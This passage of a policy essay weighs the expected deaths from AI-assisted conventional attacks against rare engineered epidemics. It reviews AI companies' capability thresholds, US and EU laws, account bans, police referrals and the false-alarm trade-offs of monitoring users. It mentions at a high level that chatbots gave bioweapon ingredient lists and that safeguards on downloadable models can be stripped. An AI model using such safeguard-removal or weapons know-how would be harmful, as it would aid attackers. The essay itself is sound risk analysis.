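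All exotic weapons together account for 0.2 percent of recorded terrorist attacks. If would-be attackers who gained the ability to use a contagious weapon chose one at the same rate, AI would add roughly 90 deaths a year instead of 12,000, fewer than the benchmark of 558 for conventional attacks. The two totals would be equal if a little over 1 percent of these attackers chose a contagious weapon. This rough calculation applies an American rate to the whole world, but it shows how much premise 5 depends on premise 2. Nobody knows whether the historical share would hold if many more people had the ability.

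### Can anyone estimate such small probabilities?

An obvious reply is that nobody can tell a 1 in 40,000 chance from a 1 in 400,000 chance, because checking by observation would take many thousands of years. Anterola and colleagues gave no number for biological weapons because they lacked evidence. Righetti himself notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

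Past forecasts are not reassuring either. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent, but the forecast was too vague to judge their accuracy. If any such attack counted, 50 percent was much too low, because the terrorism database contains about seven exotic attacks a year on average, most of them little known. If the experts meant a catastrophe, none occurred, but that is compatible with a 50 percent chance.

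Multiplication can also make weak evidence look precise. Walsh took data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people, half of them using AI, wrote answers about the stages of making a biological threat. He treated their scores as probabilities, assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, and calculated that AI raised the expected toll from 500 deaths to 1,700. He offered this as a theoretical illustration, and it should be read as one because the experiment had found no statistically significant difference and a score of six out of ten is not a 60 percent chance of success. The result also covers only a single attempt and doesn't estimate how often people would make one.

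All of this is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but leaving the catastrophe out treats its probability as zero, which is a less plausible estimate. Uncertainty can even raise the expected toll. Righetti's figures are medians, and his range extends much further above the median than below it. If the uncertainty is skewed in the way usual for such models, the average is about four times the median. But that average depends heavily on the most alarming assumptions, so it deserves less trust than the median.

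This reasoning needs a limit, because anyone can imagine an attack that kills a billion people, and by the break-even formula such an attack outweighs the 25 conventional deaths if its probability exceeds 1 in 40 million. A sensible rule is to count a catastrophe only when there is evidence for each step that leads to it. Contagious weapons partly meet this standard. Natural epidemics have killed millions, a few novices have completed laboratory work resembling the relevant steps, and at least two groups with violent aims have sought biological weapons. There is still no evidence that a lone attacker could carry out all the steps.

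### Do vivid scenarios distort the estimates?

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this can spread a belief widely without any new evidence. Someone publicises a frightening possibility, more people find it plausible and repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible still. Experts and officials may join in because doubters look complacent.

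In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert describes how the scientist Rocco Casagrande went to a White House briefing in 2023 with a small container of ingredients that the chatbot Claude had recommended for starting a pandemic. Hiebert concludes that anyone with an internet connection can now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. But the container shows only that a chatbot can list ingredients. Two years later, about 95 percent of the novices with newer models and a full laboratory failed to complete the core tasks.

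Warnings from officials can have the same effect. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's Security Service, said that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He may know things the public doesn't, but people who hear the warning can't check its basis, and many will repeat it as though it were a finding.

This objection explains how people could come to believe in the danger even if it were small, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, since a cascade can also form around a true belief. The same bias could also lead people to overestimate the danger of conventional attacks, because almost everyone has seen news coverage of a truck driven into a crowd and can picture it. Nobody has seen an epidemic started by terrorists, although the memory of COVID-19 probably makes one easier to imagine.

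People who study the subject do publish results that count against the fear, such as the null results from RAND and the laboratory trial, and this is some evidence against a cascade. Righetti also had six experts and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, review his work. Their median estimate was that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, half the increase he estimated. This is some reassurance that he isn't simply alarmed. But the reviewers started from his model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be.

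### Deaths that are already happening

The third reply is as much moral as statistical. It can seem wrong to neglect the people killed in conventional attacks every week in order to protect others from an engineered epidemic that may never happen.

Conventional attacks certainly kill people, but it is unclear from the known cases how much AI contributed to those deaths. Weighing these attacks against rare catastrophic ones therefore means comparing two uncertain effects of AI. The existing death toll is a strong reason to spend money on policing and protecting public places, but it is a reason to change AI systems only to the extent that the changes would prevent some of those deaths.

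There is still some case for putting common attacks first. A safeguard against them can show results within a few years, and we can correct it if it fails. A useless safeguard against a rare catastrophe will probably look the same as a perfect one for decades. Someone can understand the arithmetic and still prefer being confident of saving some lives to having a small chance of saving very many. But that preference is hard to defend when the difference in expected deaths is large, since the people who would die in an epidemic are as real as any other future victims.

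### How the ranking changes

The next table assumes a contagious attack that would kill a million people and varies how much AI adds to its yearly probability. It compares the expected deaths with both conventional benchmarks, the invented figure of 25 deaths and the figure of 558 based on a 10 percent rise in terrorism deaths. The last column gives the chance of 50 years passing without an attack attributable to AI.

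| Added yearly probability | Added expected deaths a year | Larger than 25? | Larger than 558? | Chance of no such attack in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | No | No | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Yes | No | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes | 61% |

Righetti's scenario is close to the bottom row. Someone who thinks AI is far from his thresholds, or that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, might choose one of the top two rows. Reasonable people can disagree by a factor of a hundred, which is enough to reverse the ranking on the tougher benchmark.

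Ranking by likelihood instead puts conventional attacks first in every row. AI-assisted stabbings and bombings are far more likely next year than an AI-assisted epidemic, so Brobst is right that conventional attacks are the most likely violent misuse of AI. But this ranking leaves out severity, and it would also put minor vandalism above murder. It suits a police force preparing for what its officers will face next month. A company deciding which abilities to withhold from millions of users has more reason to look at expected deaths, because if it misjudges the risk of an epidemic, it may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

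On that measure, contagious weapons should probably rank first, mainly because even a very low probability is enough to put them there. That ranking doesn't extend to chemical and radiological weapons, because a homemade bomb can kill as many people as most of them can, far more people try to build bombs, and AI could plausibly help with either.

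## How AI companies and laws treat conventional attacks

The leading AI companies' safety commitments roughly follow that ranking, though they give chemical weapons more weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has committed to add safeguards. All three have thresholds for biological weapons, but none has one for attacks with vehicles, blades, guns or ordinary bombs. Those attacks fall under the companies' rules for users.

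The 2016 truck attack in Nice, which killed 86 people, is a good test case for the present rules because it is the deadliest vehicle ramming on record. If a chatbot gave a driver substantial help with an attack on that scale, would any of those rules have required the company to assess that risk before releasing the model?

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in one of them, OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm is net new if nobody could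 have caused it with the tools available in about 2021.

An attack like the 2016 truck attack in Nice fails two of these tests. The Nice attack killed 86 people and injured more than 400, well short of thousands, and the driver carried it out without AI.

A much deadlier conventional attack could pass both tests. OpenAI's test for a net new harm covers who could cause it and at what cost, as well as whether anyone could. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, but they required an organisation with money, recruits and years to prepare. If AI enabled one untrained person to kill that many people with ordinary weapons, the harm would be both severe and net new. None of the known cases comes close to that.

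OpenAI uses the severity test to choose which areas to track, not to screen individual attacks. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, even if that threat would kill few people. Help with a chemical attack like the one on the Tokyo subway could therefore count, although the attack in Nice killed at least six times as many people. Including small chemical attacks is hard to justify by severity, since most chemical weapons belong in the same category as bombs by that measure.

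OpenAI's testing reflects the difference between biological and chemical weapons better than its categories do. The company prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it treats the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. The commentary in TIME objects to this kind of substitution because making and using sarin involves different technical steps from making and using a virus.

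The other two companies word their thresholds differently, with the same result for a ramming. Anterola and colleagues compared all three companies' thresholds and found that they mainly track hacking, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for hacking depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic never settled on a threshold for hacking and removed the category in February 2026. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) found that none of the three companies treats terrorism as a distinct risk in these frameworks. OpenAI mentions terrorists only as possible users of exotic weapons.

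Google DeepMind's wording would matter more if it applied to violence in general, because expected harm can come from many small attacks as well as one large one. OpenAI's threshold for hacking also covers AI that increases the volume of existing kinds of attack, so OpenAI already accepts that ordinary attacks can add up. But hacking is a special case, because one hacker with AI might attack thousands of targets, whereas every vehicle ramming requires another person willing to drive into a crowd.

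OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the highest level for hacking.

### The laws

A law can set a much lower threshold for the number of victims and still leave out a vehicle ramming. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to manage catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues summarise the threshold in both as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The truck attack in Nice meets that threshold on deaths alone, and an attack that killed far fewer people could meet it if it seriously injured enough others.

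But under California's law, the deaths count only if the model gave expert-level help with an exotic weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Advice to a human driver meets none of these conditions. The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which would include most of what a chatbot could tell a driver. New York's legislators amended their law to follow California's closely, so the deaths probably wouldn't count there either.

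OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company applies these rules. It uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths from a single incident, but assesses only four kinds of risk: hacking, exotic weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes anything a model does on its own that would be murder if a person did it. The deaths would therefore count if an AI system took over a truck and killed 86 people, but not if it advised a human driver who killed the same number. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

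The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks. Heath's summary of the code adds high-yield explosives to the exotic weapons, but OpenAI's account of its duties under the code doesn't include them. The code leaves more room for conventional attacks than the American laws do, because companies are also expected to look for other risks to public safety. A company could add conventional attacks to its own list, but it would have trouble justifying the addition, since EU law focuses on risks specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can discuss truck attacks.

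| Rule | What it covers | Would advice for a ramming like Nice count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's thresholds | Three areas that could cause thousands of deaths or injuries | No |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Named abilities, none concerning conventional attacks | No |
| Google DeepMind's thresholds | Named abilities, none concerning conventional attacks | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused in certain ways | No |
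| New York's RAISE Act | The same figures as California | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks and any others a company identifies | Probably not |

These answers concern what a company has to assess in advance. They don't mean that a chatbot is allowed to help a murderer, or that a company would avoid a lawsuit if its chatbot did.

### Rules for users, and reports to the police

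Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ban the use of their products for terrorism. The companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and use automated systems to look for violations that staff can review. A company can close a violator's account and, in serious cases, tell the police. These measures apply to harm of any scale, from a single stabbing to an epidemic. OpenAI cites them when defending its high bar for severe harm, noting that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

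These rules commit the companies to less than the thresholds do. A company is supposed to withhold a model that reaches a threshold until the safeguards are good enough, but it can release one that often helps with knife attacks without breaking its own framework. Companies also publish less about these tests. Heath found that OpenAI and Anthropic mention extremism in recent system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests, but neither defines the word. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash contained nothing similar.

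The attack in Tumbler Ridge exposed a weakness in how OpenAI used these measures. The company had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier but did not tell the police, because it judged that the chats fell short of its standard for a report. Blocking an account stops a person from using one product but doesn't alert anyone who could check whether that person has a gun.

OpenAI now reports more about its referrals to law enforcement. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 October it also announced new limits on what ChatGPT will say about past massacres and their perpetrators. ChatGPT won't piece together how an attacker carried out a massacre, or closely compare how deadly different attacks were. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", even if the details are available elsewhere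 online.

This clearly departs from the test for net new harms, under which information available elsewhere hardly matters. It fits the evidence that attackers imitate each other, since a killer looking for an attack to copy may care more about a vivid account than about secret information. It will also inconvenience journalists and researchers, who have good reasons to compare attacks.

ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if nothing suggests violent intent. Adults will get more cautious answers if their recent chats contain warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received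 an alert when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence.

Ending the conversation could backfire by removing a chance to calm the person down, though it also removes a source of encouragement if the chatbot was making them angrier. OpenAI could test different responses to learn which effect is larger. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

OpenAI's October changes answer part of Brobst's complaint, since almost everything in them concerns conventional violence.

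Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. A claim that a company misled its customers doesn't require 50 deaths, so these suits could put pressure on OpenAI over harms that the catastrophic-risk laws don't cover. But the suits address harm that people have already suffered, and courts may take years to decide what OpenAI owes them.

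### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it set its bar high so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. A high bar is also practical, because withholding a model is a drastic step that makes sense only if the model can do something dangerous that earlier tools could not. Almost any chatbot can give some help to a person planning a stabbing, so a threshold low enough to include that help would not distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

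Companies can also correct mistakes about conventional attacks more easily than mistakes about epidemics. If a model turns out to help bomb-makers, its developer can change the safeguards after the first few cases.

These are good arguments against using the same kind of threshold for every weapon, but weaker arguments for making no advance commitment about conventional attacks. A 10 percent rise in worldwide terrorism deaths would mean thousands more deaths within a decade, yet it would never reach OpenAI's thresholds because the attacks would be of a familiar kind. A company could instead commit to measuring how much a new model helps with homemade bombs, and to fixing the safeguards if the help increases, without treating the model as a potential catastrophe.

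The terrorism researcher Andrew Glazzard and colleagues argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many predicted threats rest on worst-case reasoning. If they are right, AI-enabled terrorism as a whole gets too much attention, and shifting some of that attention from exotic weapons to conventional ones would not correct this.

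This objection is strong for attacks in which AI only replaces a web search, but weaker for organised groups. Glazzard and colleagues wrote before the interviews in which former Boko Haram members described using AI routinely over several years were published. Greater efficiency could also let a group that attacks every week kill many more people, even if its methods stay the same.

### Proposals for closing the gap

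In Breaking Defense, Brobst argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much importance as exotic ones, by hiring specialists in terrorism and ordinary weapons and by considering how likely each threat is as well as how large. He also wants them to work with police and intelligence agencies to find accounts used for illegal activity, even when the chats break no rule. He considers it most important that they strengthen safeguards on conventional weapons, particularly against translating technical manuals and designing replacement parts.

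The last proposal is better targeted than a general demand for more refusals. Few ordinary users need help operating a captured heavy machine gun, though some soldiers, collectors and historians do, and such help could be valuable to a group that already has the gun. But many downloadable models can translate, so the safeguard would delay a group that depends on commercial chatbots and do little against one that runs its own model.

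Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism concentrates on that second group. He wants developers to treat terrorist misuse as its own category and test for it before release, using published tests built by specialists. The tests would separately measure how readily a model helps and how useful its help is. He also wants any company that plans to release a powerful model for download to try removing the safeguards first and publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove, the company might have to restrict or cancel the release. Companies that host models for others would have to check on customers who run versions without safeguards.

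Hadley is right that this problem needs a separate answer. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't close their accounts, read their chats or call the police. But cancelling a release would deprive many legitimate users of the model, which is a large loss if the main gain is to withhold help with attacks that need little of it. The case for cancelling is stronger for models that give substantial help with explosives or biological weapons.

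Heath's proposals, published in August 2026, would mostly bring terrorism expertise into AI governance. Companies, governments and outside specialists would regularly test models for terrorist misuse, and a shared system would collect, check and pass on reports of it. Government AI bodies would get permanent staff and funding for work on terrorism. Heath consults for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a startup that works on such testing, so he would have a commercial interest in more of it.

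Heath notes that a bill in the US Congress would require annual assessments for six years of how terrorists use AI, but would put no duties on developers. Among the authorities he reviews, only the EU's AI Office has real power to enforce its rules, including by fining companies, but terrorism is not among the risks listed in its code.

A category for terrorism would fill only part of the gap. Most drivers who ram pedestrians in richer countries have no known political motive, and neither do several of the known attackers who used AI. Company tests that covered only terrorists could miss the driver in Mannheim and many school attackers. A category for mass violence, whatever the motive, would fit the evidence better.

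### False alarms

Reporting dangerous users, unlike refusing their questions, can stop an attack even if the chatbot added nothing to the attacker's abilities, because the chats reveal the plan. But so few users are planning attacks that even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The company has three ways to decide whom to report.

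| What leads to a report | Planners reported | Other people reported | Reports that concern a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about vehicles, routes or crowds | 50 | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Repeated talk of hurting people | 50 | 10,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| The same talk, after staff review | 45 | 100 | About 1 in 3 |

In the top row, the system flags half the planners and 1 percent of everyone else. One percent of 100 million is a million people, most of them arranging deliveries, holidays or street parties. If police spent an hour on each report, more than 500 officers would need a year to check them all, and the system would still have missed half the planners.

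Talk of hurting people is a much better signal. In the middle row, it flags only 1 in 10,000 of the other users, including novelists and people venting. Staff then read the chats, dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms and wrongly dismiss 10 percent of the planners. The share of reports that concern a planner depends heavily on their judgement. If they dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms instead of 99, only about 1 report in 12 would concern a planner. A stricter standard for reporting would mean fewer innocent people reported to the police but more missed cases like Tumbler Ridge.

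OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in one quarter, or fewer than one per million users, so it is clearly not reporting people just for asking about trucks. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for judging the number. The referrals would have exposed nearly 70 planners if a third of them concerned real plans, but only one if 1 in 200 did. The safety report due in 2027 would be much more useful if it included how many referrals the police found credible and how many known attackers the company had never flagged.

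False alarms do harm beyond wasting police time. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who wrote a violent story, and people who fear being reported may stop confiding in a chatbot that would have discouraged them from violence. Some will switch to a model on their own computer, where no company can see warning signs. Brobst's proposal to look for suspicious accounts that break no rules carries this risk, because it could push companies towards the top row of the table.

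### Different attacks need different responses

Refusing to answer questions about method does almost nothing to prevent rammings and stabbings. Nearly all such questions are innocent, and an attacker can manage without an answer. When a person has said they want to hurt someone, a model can still decline to help, discourage the attack and flag the conversation, without treating everyone who asks about road closures as a suspect.

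Refusals are more useful against homemade bombs, because detailed instructions have fewer innocent uses and many people who try to build bombs fail for lack of knowledge. Improvised chemical weapons are similar, yet models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark refused requests about them far less often than requests about explosives. Raising that refusal rate to match would be a fairly easy improvement.

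For contagious weapons, the possible death toll can justify safeguards that sometimes get in the way of legitimate biologists. Blocking drivers' questions would inconvenience far more people and save far fewer lives.

Much of the best protection against conventional attacks doesn't involve AI. After the attacks in Nice and Berlin in 2016, Western governments put more effort into protecting pedestrian areas, often with barriers strong enough to stop a truck. A barrier works whatever the driver's motive and whether or not he consulted a chatbot. It also protects pedestrians from drivers who lose control, and unlike monitoring chatbot users, it carries no risk of an innocent person being reported to the police.

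Rammings kill so few people that if AI made them 10 percent deadlier, perfect safeguards in every AI model would save only about four lives a year. Barriers that prevented a tenth of ramming deaths would save about as many, even if AI made no difference to the attacks. But barriers would cost much more, because a city has to pay for each place it protects, and it can't protect every pavement.

Some attackers would also switch to another method, as many hijackers did when airports installed metal detectors. A person who gives up on a ramming attack may use a knife instead, so the barrier would save lives only if the knife attack killed fewer people than the ramming would have.

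Governments can restrict the sale of bomb ingredients and ask shops to report suspicious purchases. These controls limit access to materials, which is the barrier that a chatbot's advice lowers least. They would remain useful even if AI models became excellent at teaching bomb-making, and they would also apply to people using models that no company can monitor.
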